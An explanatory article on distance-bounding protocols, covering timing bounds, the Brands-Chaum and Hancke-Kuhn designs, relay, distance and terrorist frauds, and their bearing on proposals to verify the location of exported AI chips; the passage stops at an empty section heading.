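# Distance-bounding protocols and the limits of secure positioning

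## How a timed reply limits distance

Distance bounding puts an upper limit on how far away a device is. The verifier sends the device, called the prover, an unpredictable message, called the challenge, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a given time must have come from within a given distance.

Brands and Chaum introduced distance bounding in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). According to Rasmussen and Čapkun in *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, it was meant to prevent a fraud in which a criminal secretly connects a customer's smart card to a genuine cash machine somewhere else. The card was the verifier and the cash machine the prover, the reverse of what one might expect. Researchers have since applied the technique mostly to contactless payment, electronic keys and door badges.

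A timed reply to one verifier limits the prover's distance but does not establish its position. Several verifiers at different places can combine their limits to check where the prover is, and this works well against a single cheating device. However, a 2009 theorem shows that cooperating devices can imitate a device at a place where none of them is, unless something about the real device resists copying. Both results now matter for policy because proposals to locate exported AI chips also rely on timed replies.

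### The distance formula

Let the prover be at distance d, and let signals travel at speed v. The challenge takes a time d/v to arrive. The prover then spends a time t working out its reply, and the reply takes another d/v to get back. The round-trip time T on the verifier's clock is therefore

T = 2d/v + t

and solving for the distance gives

d = v(T − t)/2.

For a cooperative prover on a direct line, the distance is v(T − t)/2, where T is the measured round-trip time, v is the signal speed, and t is the time the prover takes to produce its reply. The verifier cannot measure how much of T the prover spent producing its reply, so for security v must be the highest speed any signal could have, and t the shortest time in which any prover, however well equipped, could produce the reply. A prover at distance D then cannot get its reply back sooner than 2D/v + t, so D is at most v(T − t)/2. This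 upper limit is called the distance bound.

Light covers about 300,000 km per second in vacuum, and radio in air is nearly as fast. In optical fibre the speed is roughly 200,000 km per second, the figure that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. With t set to zero, the conversions are:

| Round-trip time | Distance bound, vacuum | Distance bound, fibre |
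|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |

Much of the literature gives figures twice as large as those in the table. Čapkun and Hubaux (2006), in *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks*, equate a nanosecond with 30 cm, and IAPS multiplies milliseconds by 200 km. These conversions are for one-way travel time, so they agree with the table once the round-trip time is halved.

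If the verifier sets the signal speed v too low or the processing time t too high, the bound can be too small and a cheater can pass. If the verifier subtracts 10 nanoseconds for processing and the cheater's hardware needs almost none, the cheater can be 1.5 m farther away than the bound indicates. If the verifier assumes fibre speed, a 10-millisecond round trip gives a bound of 1,000 km, but a cheater using a radio link at close to the vacuum speed of light could be almost 1,500 km away. Setting t to zero and v to the speed of light in vacuum removes both errors. However, it puts the bounds for honest provers well above their real distances, because their signals take detours and their electronics take time to respond.

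A verifier that wants honest provers to pass must allow for delays beyond straight-line travel time. Suppose it accepts any reply within 10 milliseconds from a device that should be 300 km away. A straight-line round trip at light speed takes 2 milliseconds. The other 8 are timing slack, which a cheater can use to be up to 1,200 km farther away.

A verifier could measure distance by timing the challenge in one direction only, an approach that Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues consider in *Security of Distance-Bounding*. The verifier records when it sent the challenge, the prover reports when the challenge arrived, and the difference is the travel time. This requires two precise, synchronised clocks, and a dishonest prover can appear closer by reporting an earlier arrival time. With a round trip, the verifier reads both times off its own clock, so it doesn't rely on the prover to report one.

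Who starts the exchange also matters for AI chips. IAPS describes, as a simplification, a chip that sends out a message containing the current time, and it treats who starts the exchange as an implementation detail with possible security implications. But an owner who can set the chip's clock forward can make the message's travel time appear as short as they like, and only starting the exchange with a challenge from the verifier prevents this.

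### Late, but never early

If a prover is 300 m from the verifier and its processing time is negligible, a radio challenge arrives after 1 microsecond and the reply returns 1 microsecond later. If the prover delays its reply by 2 microseconds, the verifier computes a distance of 600 m. Nothing prevents a prover from delaying its reply to appear farther away than it is.

To appear only 150 m away, the prover would have to get its reply back to the verifier 1 microsecond after the verifier sends the challenge. The reply takes that long just to travel back, so the prover would have to send it at the moment the challenge leaves the verifier, a microsecond before the challenge reaches the prover. Rasmussen and Čapkun write that the prover "can only delay its reply".

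This holds on two conditions. The prover must be unable to predict the challenge, and the reply must depend on it. If the reply were always the same password, a distant prover could send it ahead of time, and the verifier would measure a short round trip that had nothing to do with distance. (A lucky guess has the same effect. A challenge of one bit gives even odds, so protocols ask many times over.)

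An outsider who interferes with an honest prover's signals faces the same limit. Čapkun and Hubaux point out that such an attacker can jam a radio signal and replay it later, which adds time, but cannot make it travel faster. In systems that measure distance by ultrasound, however, two attackers with a radio link between them can relay the signal far faster than sound travels and make two distant devices seem near each other. The v in the formula therefore has to be the speed of the fastest signal anyone could use, even if the honest devices use a slower one.

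A fast reply rules out every location beyond the bound, but a slow reply leaves almost every location possible. The prover may be far away, the network may be congested, or the owner may have told the device to wait, and the verifier can't distinguish these cases from the measured time alone.

### Keys, signatures, nonces and commitments

Timing shows that something nearby answered. To tie the answer to a particular device, protocols add cryptography, and four terms from it recur.

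A secret key is a long random number that a device stores and outsiders cannot feasibly guess. Sometimes the prover and the verifier share one key, and each can recognise messages the other made with it. In the other common arrangement, the device keeps its key to itself and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check messages made with the secret key, but not to make them.

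Under this second arrangement, a device computes a digital signature from a message and its secret key. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature is used to detect unauthorised changes to the data and to establish who signed. The recipient can also show it to a third party as evidence. A signature is evidence that somebody used the key, but it does not show where the key was at the time. If two devices hold the same key, nobody can tell their signatures apart.

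The shortest definition of a nonce that NIST lists is "a value that is used only once". Including a fresh nonce in an exchange exposes an attacker who merely replays a recording of an old exchange. Some of the NIST definitions also allow a timestamp or a running counter, but a distance-bounding challenge has to be a random nonce, because a prover could work out the next timestamp or counter value and answer before the challenge arrived.

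A commitment lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. Čapkun and Hubaux require it to be binding, meaning the sender cannot change the value after committing to it, and hiding, meaning the receiver learns nothing about the value until the sender opens the commitment. A simple commitment scheme uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The sender joins the value to some random data and sends the fingerprint of the whole. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the value and the random data, and the receiver recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. The sender cannot change the value because finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible.

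Computing a signature takes far longer than a radio signal takes to cross a room, so protocols for short distances do the slow cryptography before or after the timed exchange and keep the exchange itself as simple as possible.

### Why a GPS reading proves little to anyone else

Distance bounding is needed even though a cheap GPS receiver can find its own position to within a few metres. The receiver calculates that position from satellite broadcasts, and everyone else gets only its report of the result. Čapkun and Hubaux call such a system node-centric, and they call a system infrastructure-centric if the surrounding stations work out where the device is. Cheating a node-centric system takes no skill, since whoever controls the device can simply report another position.

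Signing the location report does not help much. An early proposal for stopping relay fraud, which Avoine and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt, was to have the prover sign its GPS coordinates. This stops a third party from altering them on the way, but the prover can still sign false ones. Čapkun and Hubaux allow for an exception in which the receiver and the key are sealed in a module that the owner cannot tamper with. However, the module still relies on the signals that reach its antenna, and civilian GPS signals are easy to fake. In 2006 Čapkun and Hubaux estimated that a satellite simulator cost $10,000 to $50,000 to buy, or $1,000 a month to rent. IAPS cites a later demonstration that cost about $200, and a team from the University of Texas at Austin that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. Military GPS uses codes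 that attackers cannot reproduce, but commercial hardware has no access to them. A chip in a data centre also does not reliably receive satellite signals, because it is surrounded by metal and radio interference.

Timing over the internet is far coarser. IAPS puts the precision at about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method, compared with 3 m for GPS in good conditions. The advantage is that the verifier makes the measurement itself.

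### Three different claims about location

A single timed exchange can establish that the prover is within distance d of the verifier. On a map, the prover could be anywhere inside a disc of radius d centred on the verifier.

A timed reply to one verifier places the prover within a disc, which cannot single out a point unless the verifier is practically next to the prover. Checking from a distance that a device is at a particular point takes several verifiers placed around that point, and some reason to believe that the same device answered all of them.

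The claim that a device is not in a particular country is often the easiest location claim to support. One timed reply is enough if it places the device within a disc that lies entirely outside that country. IAPS treats this as a separate "anti-smuggling" problem and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while general geolocation still has unresolved issues.

How easily a verifier can rule out a location depends on how far away that location is. IAPS gives the distance from Seoul to Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, as about 600 km. A verifier in Seoul that assumes the vacuum speed can rule out Qingdao if the reply takes less than 4 milliseconds. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a verifier there would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad.

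Now suppose that the reply in Seoul takes 8 milliseconds. The disc then has a radius of 1,200 km and includes Qingdao, in China. The chip may well be in Seoul, behind a slow connection. Its owner has failed to show that it is outside China, but that doesn't prove it is inside. Timing lets a willing owner support a claim about a chip's location, which is how IAPS presents it. It is poorly suited to finding a chip whose owner wants to hide it, although a refusal to answer can prompt an investigation.

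Governments have become interested in timed replies because of chip smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, and Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and officials have no dependable way to learn where it ends up. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location of advanced AI chips. It was one of at least four chip-export bills before Congress in November 2026, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March includes timed replies as one of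 several options, along with on-site audits. Timed replies are attractive because they are harder to fake than GPS, and IAPS expects that they would probably need no new hardware on the chip. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the alternatives and judges timing, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most robust and feasible approach, but says it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

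## The rapid challenge-response exchange, step by step

Distance-bounding protocols run in phases to keep slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. First, in a slow phase, the verifier and prover do the calculations needed for the exchange. Then, in the fast phase, the verifier sends single random bits and times each one-bit reply. Finally, it checks the times and replies, in some protocols using a last slow message from the prover. This structure is still standard, and *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, a 2026 paper, keeps it for protocols that send single qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, in the fast phase.

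In *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues sort most designs into two families. Protocols modelled on Brands and Chaum's end with a signed message from the prover, while those modelled on Hancke and Kuhn's *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005) end when the last timed reply arrives.

### Commit, answer, open, sign

Brands and Chaum designed several variants. The one below protects against outsiders and also against a dishonest prover acting alone.

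1. The prover picks n random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge bit c and starts its clock. The prover takes the next of its committed bits, m, and immediately returns r = m XOR c, which means that it sends m unchanged if c is 0 and flipped if c is 1. The verifier stops its clock. The two devices do this n times, with a new c and the next m each time.
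3. The prover opens the commitment, which reveals all its bits m.
4. The prover signs the full list of challenges it received and replies it sent, and sends the signature.

The verifier accepts if every reply arrived in time, every reply equals m XOR c, the commitment opens correctly, and the signature matches the verifier's own record of the exchange. For example, with four rounds, a prover that has committed to 1011 and receives the challenges 0110 replies 1101.

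Without the commitment, a distant prover could cheat in every round by sending a random r before the challenge c arrived and afterwards claiming whichever m made the equation true. The commitment fixes every m before the first challenge, so a prover that answers early has to guess c, and it guesses right half the time.

The commitment also has to hide the bits. Otherwise, an attacker beside the verifier could read them, answer every challenge on time, pass the same challenges on to the distant prover without a time limit, and collect a valid signature.

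Hancke and Kuhn describe a simpler variant of the protocol without the commitment. The prover replies with random bits that are independent of the challenges, then authenticates the full lists of challenges and replies at the end. This stops outsiders, but the verifier has to trust the prover to wait for each challenge before replying.

The verifier can check the replies only after the prover opens the commitment and reveals the bits m. Until then, it cannot tell a correct reply from a random one. If the prover never opened the commitment, it could send arbitrary replies before the challenges arrived and then sign them.

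The signature ties the exchange to the prover's key. Without it, any device near the verifier could commit to bits of its own, answer correctly and pass as the prover.

The prover signs the challenges it received, which protects against an attacker who queries it early. If it signed only its name and a nonce, an attacker could run the timed rounds with the distant, honest prover in advance, using made-up challenges. One reply reveals m, since m = r XOR c, so the attacker could then answer the verifier correctly in every timed round and forward the prover's signature. Because the signature covers the challenges, it matches the verifier's record only if the attacker guessed all n of them.

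The attacker can also answer the verifier with guesses first and then send the true challenges to the prover. The signed challenges are then correct, but the signed replies match the attacker's only if every guess was correct. With either order, the attacker's chance of success is 1/2 per round and (1/2)^n over all n rounds. Replaying a recording of an old session is no better, because it helps only if the verifier repeats all n challenges.

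A quantum protocol from 2017 relies on its last message to an extreme degree. According to *Security evaluation of quantum distance-bounding protocols via semidefinite programming* (2026), an attacker who simply reflects the verifier's signals always passes the protocol's timed rounds. The verifier can detect the attack only by checking the message authentication code at the end, which is the shared-key counterpart of a signature.

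### Two registers and no signature

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for contactless tokens that have no battery and draw power from the reader's radio field. They wanted to avoid a final signature because it has to travel over a slower, error-free channel. In their protocol, the prover and verifier share a secret key.

1. The verifier and the prover send each other a nonce.
2. Each device feeds the key and both nonces into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Both obtain the same 2n bits. They put the first n into a register called R0 and the other n into a register called R1.
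3. The verifier sends a random challenge bit and starts its clock. If the bit is 0, the prover returns the next bit of R0, and if it is 1, the next bit of R1. The prover discards the bit at the same place in the other register. They do this n times.

The verifier accepts if every reply came in time and matches its own copy of the registers. This is the eight-round example that Hancke and Kuhn give:

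| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shared key makes the missing steps unnecessary. The prover needs no commitment because the key and the nonces fix the registers before the first challenge, and it has nothing to open because the verifier computes the registers itself. The replies also identify the prover, since nobody without the key can compute them. An impostor who guesses the replies succeeds with probability (1/2)^n, so too few rounds would weaken both the identification and the distance check.

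The prover must never reveal both bits for the same round. If the prover ran the protocol twice with the same nonces, an attacker could send only zeros the first time and only ones the second, and so learn the contents of both registers. The prover prevents this by using a new nonce for every run. Hancke and Kuhn made that nonce optional for tokens too slow to complete two runs in the time the verifier allows. Such a token needs a filter to stop an attacker from driving its clock at double speed.

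The protocol is still used as a building block. In *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026) call it canonical and propose distance bounding as part of a fix for how Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices reconnect.

### Three quarters against one half

In one attack, the attacker stands near the verifier and has a link to an honest prover far away. The attacker relays the nonces, so the prover loads the right registers. Before the verifier starts its timed rounds, the attacker runs all n rounds with the prover, using guessed challenges, and receives one register bit for each.

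Then the verifier sends its real challenges. In half the rounds, on average, the attacker guessed the challenge correctly and already holds the right reply. In the other half the prover has discarded the bit that the attacker now needs. The attacker has to guess it and is right half the time. The chance of a correct reply is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

per round, and (3/4)^n for the whole exchange.

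Over 32 rounds, an attacker with a 3/4 chance of passing each round succeeds about once in 10,000 tries, while one with a 1/2 chance succeeds about twice in 10 billion. If retries are unlimited, the attacker with the 3/4 chance has a 63% probability of succeeding within 10,000 tries. The verifier needs 78 rounds to reduce that attacker's chance per try to 2^-32. Hancke and Kuhn estimate that their protocol needs about twice as many rounds as Brands and Chaum's, but the ratio is closer to 2.4.

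A distant dishonest prover also succeeds with probability 3/4 per round. It knows both registers, and in half the rounds they hold the same bit, which it can send before the challenge arrives. In the remaining rounds it has to guess.

The prover can do better if it chooses its nonce after seeing the verifier's, because it can then try many nonces and keep the one whose registers differ in the fewest places. With 32 rounds and a million nonces, it will probably find registers that differ in at most three places. It then has at least a one-in-eight chance of passing. Making the prover send its nonce first prevents this, provided the prover cannot predict the verifier's.

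The choice of pseudorandom function also matters, because its output need not look random to someone who holds the key. *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats*, by Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade, describes functions that return two identical registers for one special nonce. A prover that uses this nonce can send every reply early and always pass.

Choosing the two registers differently can't bring the success probabilities of both the outsider and the dishonest prover below 3/4. Suppose the two possible replies in a round are equal with probability q. The dishonest prover succeeds whenever they are equal and half the time when they differ, so its success probability is 1/2 + q/2. The outsider already has one of the two replies, and the verifier asks for that one half the time. When the verifier asks for the other and q is at most 1/2, the outsider's best guess is that the replies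 differ, which gives it a success probability of 1 − q/2 overall. These two probabilities add up to 3/2, so they can't both be below 3/4. If q is above 1/2, both attackers succeed with probability greater than 3/4.

With random registers, q = 1/2, so each attacker has a 3/4 chance of success per round. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the XOR makes the two replies always different, so q = 0. This lowers the dishonest prover's chance to 1/2, but an outsider who has queried the prover in advance always passes the timed rounds, so the protocol needs its final signature. Avoine and colleagues report in their survey that, without a final signature, the two attackers' per-round success probabilities add up to at least 3/2 in any protocol whose replies depend only on the current challenge.

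Designers can get below this limit by making replies depend on earlier challenges too. In a protocol by Avoine and Tchamkerten, the reply bits are arranged in trees, and each challenge selects the branch to follow. An attacker who guessed one challenge wrongly has explored the wrong branch and must guess the remaining replies in that tree. According to the formulas in Avoine and colleagues' survey, eight trees of four levels cover 32 rounds and cut the outsider's chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 650,000. They take 240 bits of memory instead of 64. A single tree for all 32 rounds would lower the chance further, but it would take about a gigabyte, far too much for a contactless card.

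### Wrong bits on a noisy channel

So far the verifier has insisted on n correct replies. Very short radio pulses are easy to corrupt, however, so a practical verifier has to accept a prover that gets at least k of the n bits right. The attacker benefits from the same tolerance. At 3/4 per round, the chance of getting at least k right is

P = Σ C(n, i) × (3/4)^i × (1/4)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n,

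where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of n. The table uses this formula, and its equivalent for 1/2, on the assumption that noise spoils one round in a hundred for an honest prover and none for the attacker.

| Rounds | Wrong bits allowed | Attacker with 3/4 per round | Attacker with 1/2 per round | Honest prover rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 28% |
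| 32 | 2 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 8 million | 0.4% |
| 32 | 4 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% |
| 64 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 27 trillion | 0.05% |

A verifier that allows no errors rejects more than a quarter of honest attempts. Allowing two wrong bits nearly eliminates these rejections but makes an attacker who succeeds in each round with probability 3/4 almost 70 times more likely to pass. Also doubling the number of rounds restores the original security. The safest assumption, used in the table, is that the attacker has a noise-free channel. A verifier that overestimates the noise lets an attacker pass off wrong guesses as transmission errors.

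A protocol can tolerate only a limited amount of noise. An attacker with a 3/4 chance of answering each round correctly gets 3n/4 of the n replies right on average, so Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006), in *So Near and Yet So Far*, require k, the number of correct replies needed to pass, to be above 3n/4. If the channel corrupts a quarter of the replies, an honest prover does no better than the attacker, and no threshold can separate them.

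Noise also removes some of the advantage of Brands and Chaum's protocol. The prover signs the exact bits, so a single transmission error makes its list differ from the verifier's and the signature check fails. To tolerate errors, the prover has to send its whole list of challenges and replies over a reliable channel. The verifier checks the signature on that list and counts the differences from its own. Hancke and Kuhn point out that this channel is much slower, and argue that their protocol finishes sooner on a noisy link despite its extra rounds.

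Another remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the verifier can correct a few errors. The prover encodes a string of k bits as n bits and uses them in the timed rounds. According to Avoine and colleagues, security depends on k alone, and the additional rounds improve only reliability. They also think the tree design would be harder to adapt to noise.

### Why the timed messages are single bits

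Sending 32 bits in one packet and timing the exchange once would seem simpler than running 32 separate rounds. Čapkun and Hubaux proposed such a version of Brands and Chaum's protocol, with one long challenge and one long reply. The verifier starts its clock when the last bit of the challenge leaves and stops it when the first bit of the reply arrives. The prover sends the reply in reverse order, so that its first bit depends on the last bit of the challenge.

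Clulow and colleagues found that a dishonest prover can gain time by guessing only that last bit. It sends the first bit of its reply early, and by the time it has to send the second, it has received what it needs for the rest. With probability 1/2 it gains up to two bit periods, however long the packet is. Guessing more bits gains more time, but each additional bit halves the chance of success. With 32 separate rounds, by contrast, a prover has to guess correctly in every round to appear closer.

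The distance this gains depends on how long a bit lasts. Clulow and colleagues give the example of the MICA2, a small wireless sensor that sends 38,400 bits per second. One bit lasts 26 microseconds, so two bit periods take 7.8 km off the distance bound, far more than the radio's 300 m range.

Packets also carry headers and checksums that a cheater can send early or ignore, and a device usually has to receive a whole packet before it can act on it. Computing a complex reply adds further uncertainty. Avoine and colleagues consider a token that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a reply, with a variation of 0.1%, or 0.1 milliseconds, which corresponds to 15 km in the distance bound. (They print an error of 30,000 km, which is a slip.) An XOR of two bits or a look-up in two registers takes only a few nanoseconds in suitable hardware.

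Exchanging single bits helps only if the radio pulses are also short. Hancke and Kuhn estimated that a common standard for contactless cards, with a data bandwidth of about 300 kHz, can resolve distance only to roughly a kilometre. They therefore proposed ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses and can resolve centimetres. Even then, a cheater may gain time within a single pulse.

### Letting the prover report its processing time

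Replying within nanoseconds requires special hardware. Čapkun and Hubaux describe an alternative, authenticated ranging, in which the prover can take any amount of time to reply. It records when the challenge arrived and when its reply left, and sends the difference in a message authenticated with its key. The verifier subtracts this processing time from the round-trip time and converts the rest into a distance. The prover still needs a clock that is precise to the nanosecond, but it doesn't need to react that fast. The two devices also don't have to keep the radio channel free while the prover works.

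Against outsiders, authenticated ranging is as secure as distance bounding. An outsider can still only delay the signals, and cannot alter the authenticated report.

The weakness is that the verifier has to trust the processing time the prover reports. Suppose the prover is 300 m away and takes 5 microseconds to reply. The signals take 2 microseconds to travel there and back, so the verifier measures 7 microseconds in total. If the prover reports 5 microseconds of processing, the verifier correctly computes 300 m. If it reports 6, the verifier computes 150 m, and if it reports 7, the prover appears to be right next to the verifier. Authenticating the report does not prevent this, because a prover can sign a false processing time just as it can sign false GPS coordinates.

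## Relays, dishonest provers and accomplices

Authenticated ranging stops outsiders but fails if the prover lies. Many distance-bounding protocols have similar gaps, so researchers test each one against several frauds. These frauds differ in who is honest, who is near the verifier and who holds the key.

| Fraud | The distant prover | Near the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | Dishonest, uses its own key | Nobody who takes part |
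| Mafia fraud | Honest and unaware of the attack | An attacker without the prover's key |
| Distance hijacking | Dishonest, uses its own key | An honest prover with a different key |
| Terrorist fraud | Dishonest, keeps its key to itself | An accomplice without the key |

All four attacks aim to make the distant prover appear close. A distant prover can attempt distance fraud by replying before the challenge arrives. An attacker can attempt mafia fraud by querying a distant honest prover in advance and then answering the verifier in the prover's name.

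Avoine and colleagues trace mafia fraud to a chess puzzle that John Conway described in 1976. In it, someone plays two grandmasters by post, copies each one's moves to the other, and so wins one game or draws both. Ordinary cryptography doesn't prevent mafia fraud, because the attacker forwards genuine messages without needing to understand them.

Distance hijacking works against Brands and Chaum's protocol. An honest prover near the verifier commits to its bits, answers the timed challenges and opens the commitment. The distant prover blocks the honest prover's signature and signs the list of challenges and replies with its own key. The verifier then attributes the fast replies to the distant prover. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the timed replies themselves depend on the key, so replies made with another prover's key would be wrong about half the time.

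### The relay attack on Chip and PIN

In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) carried out mafia fraud against Chip and PIN, the British system in which a customer inserts a payment card into a terminal and types a PIN. In their scenario, a diner puts her card into a waiter's fake terminal to pay for lunch. At about the same time, the waiter's accomplice inserts a fake card into a genuine terminal at a jeweller's to buy a diamond ring costing a hundred times as much. Two wirelessly linked laptops relay the genuine terminal's commands to the diner's card and send back the card's answers. The fake terminal also records the PIN and sends it to the accomplice. The diner sees the price of her lunch while her card authorises payment for the ring.

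Drimer and Murdoch built a relay attack from parts that cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the laptops. They replaced the electronics of a second-hand terminal from eBay and ran thin wires from the back of a real card to a circuit board. The attack worked on a live terminal in a shop, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. In a separate test, a handheld card reader still completed transactions when they added a three-second delay. In that time, a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and return.

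A stricter time limit on the existing messages would not have been enough, because many of them are predictable, so an attacker could collect the card's answers early. Drimer and Murdoch therefore adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to the card's wired contacts. Their prototype runs 64 rounds and allows no wrong bits, so an attacker who queries the card in advance succeeds about once in 100 million tries. They estimated that an attacker would have to be within about 6 m even if he exploited every timing weakness they had identified. They tested the circuit rather than a finished card, with the card's side and the terminal's side on a single programmable chip, joined by wires of up to 2 m.

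Even with this defence, the customer depends on the terminal and the bank. Only the terminal measures the round-trip time, so everyone else has to trust its record in a dispute. The bank can also let older terminals fall back to the vulnerable protocol, and at the time British customers were liable for fraudulent payments made with their PIN.

The same equipment would let a thief put a stolen card in a reader at home while an accomplice abroad makes payments with it. The thief controls the card but cannot read its key. Avoine and colleagues call such a prover a black box, and terrorist fraud with a black-box prover is no stronger than mafia fraud. Terrorist fraud becomes a separate problem when the prover is a white box, meaning that its owner has full access to its workings and can compute anything the key allows.

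### Help without the key

In *A Prover-Anonymous and Terrorist-Fraud Resistant Distance-Bounding Protocol*, Bultel, Gambs and colleagues give the example of a commuter who lends a friend a monthly travel pass for one trip, but doesn't want the friend to be able to travel on it at will afterwards. The *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* places terrorist fraud between mafia fraud and outright disclosure of the key, and calls this kind of help non-transferable.

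Terrorist fraud always succeeds against both Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and Brands and Chaum's. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover exchanges nonces with the verifier through the accomplice, computes the two registers and sends both to the accomplice, who can then answer every challenge on time. The accomplice cannot learn the key from the registers, and the next session will use different ones. In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the prover tells the accomplice the committed bits in advance. After the timed rounds, the accomplice reports the challenges to the prover, who signs them.

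In *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* (2005), Bussard and Bagga proposed a protocol in which a prover could not usefully help an accomplice without handing over the key. The only existing defence they knew of against distance, mafia and terrorist fraud together was to isolate the device in a metal cage while it answered, which is hard to deploy.

1. The prover splits its private key x into two numbers, k and e, which add up to x. The addition wraps round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. The prover chooses k at random and commits to every bit of both numbers.
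2. In each timed round, the prover returns the next bit of k if the challenge is 0, or the next bit of e if it is 1.
3. The prover opens the commitments to the bits it has sent.
4. The prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers add up to the private key behind its public key. Such a proof convinces the verifier without revealing anything else about x.

The verifier sees one bit from each pair, which is not enough to work out the key x. An accomplice has to be ready for either challenge and so needs both k and e, but anyone who has both can add them to get x. An accomplice with only one of them has a 3/4 chance of answering correctly in each round.

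Avoine and colleagues describe a flaw in the design. The verifier combines all the commitments into a single value, and the final proof concerns only that value. The prover can therefore choose a suitable value and send it to the accomplice. The accomplice commits to random bits, except for one commitment that it calculates so that the combined value matches the prover's. It cannot open that commitment, so the attack fails if the verifier asks for it, which happens with probability 1/2. Otherwise the accomplice answers every timed challenge, and the prover supplies the proof afterwards over the slow link. The accomplice learns nothing about the key.

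Distance fraud works too, because a dishonest prover need not choose k at random. Suppose the key is 27 and the numbers wrap round at 58. The prover can choose 42 and 43, which add up to 85, or 27 after wrapping. In binary they are 101010 and 101011, which differ only in the last bit, so the prover can send five of the six replies before receiving the challenges and has to guess only the last.

Even without these flaws, the protocol would deter only a prover that values its key. Bussard and Bagga assume that the key is too valuable for the prover ever to disclose. This is plausible if the key also gives access to the prover's bank account. But a prover has little reason to protect a key that opens only one door, or to keep it from an accomplice it trusts completely. The penalty is smaller in SPADE, the protocol of Bultel and colleagues. The accomplice obtains a reusable session key that lets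 it pass as the prover again, but it never learns the prover's long-term key.

Tamper-resistant hardware could prevent a device's owner from learning its key. Bussard and Bagga mention this option but prefer a protocol that does not need special, certified devices. Bultel and colleagues warn that such hardware may not be enough, because a device may store the strings for the timed replies in its network card for speed. The card is outside the protected part, so the owner could copy the strings from it for an accomplice.

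### When outsiders can get the key too

Later designers looked for less computationally demanding ways to make the key leak. In *Towards Secure Distance Bounding*, Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay describe one by Reid and colleagues. It keeps Hancke and Kuhn's first register and replaces the second with the XOR of the first register and the key. An accomplice who receives both registers can recover the key by XORing them.

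An outsider can also recover the key. The attacker sits between the verifier and a nearby honest prover and relays everything unchanged except one challenge, which the attacker flips. The prover's reply reveals a bit from the register that the verifier did not ask for. The attacker sends the verifier a random bit in place of that reply. The verifier accepts only if the random bit is correct, so its decision reveals the bit it did ask for. The two register bits for that round give the attacker one bit of the key, and repeating the attack for each round reveals the rest.

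A design by Avoine, Lauradoux and Martin prevents this attack by using three possible challenges. The replies to two of them come from random registers, and the reply to the third is the XOR of both register bits and a key bit. Any two replies reveal nothing about the key, but all three reveal it. The design also lowers the success rate of mafia fraud from 3/4 to 2/3 per round, because an attacker who queries the prover in advance has the right reply one time in three and otherwise has to guess.

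A prover can also withhold some of its help by corrupting one entry in the accomplice's reply table for some of the rounds, a case Boureanu and Vaudenay consider in *Challenges in Distance-Bounding*. With two possible challenges, each corrupted round gives the accomplice a 1/4 chance of failing. If the prover corrupts 20 rounds, the accomplice passes 0.3% of the time and can easily try the roughly one million keys that remain possible. Corrupting 80 rounds makes that search infeasible but cuts the chance of passing to 1 in 10 billion.

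Tolerance for noise makes withholding far more effective. Suppose a protocol has 1,000 rounds, uses one bit of a 1,000-bit key in each, and allows 80 wrong replies. The prover gives the accomplice complete tables for the same 920 rounds every time. The accomplice always passes but never learns the other 80 bits of the key. Gerhard Hancke discovered this attack. According to Boureanu and Vaudenay, it works on almost every protocol they compare if the protocol tolerates noise. The exceptions are SKI and a protocol by Fischlin and Onete, both from 2013.

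### Protocols with security proofs

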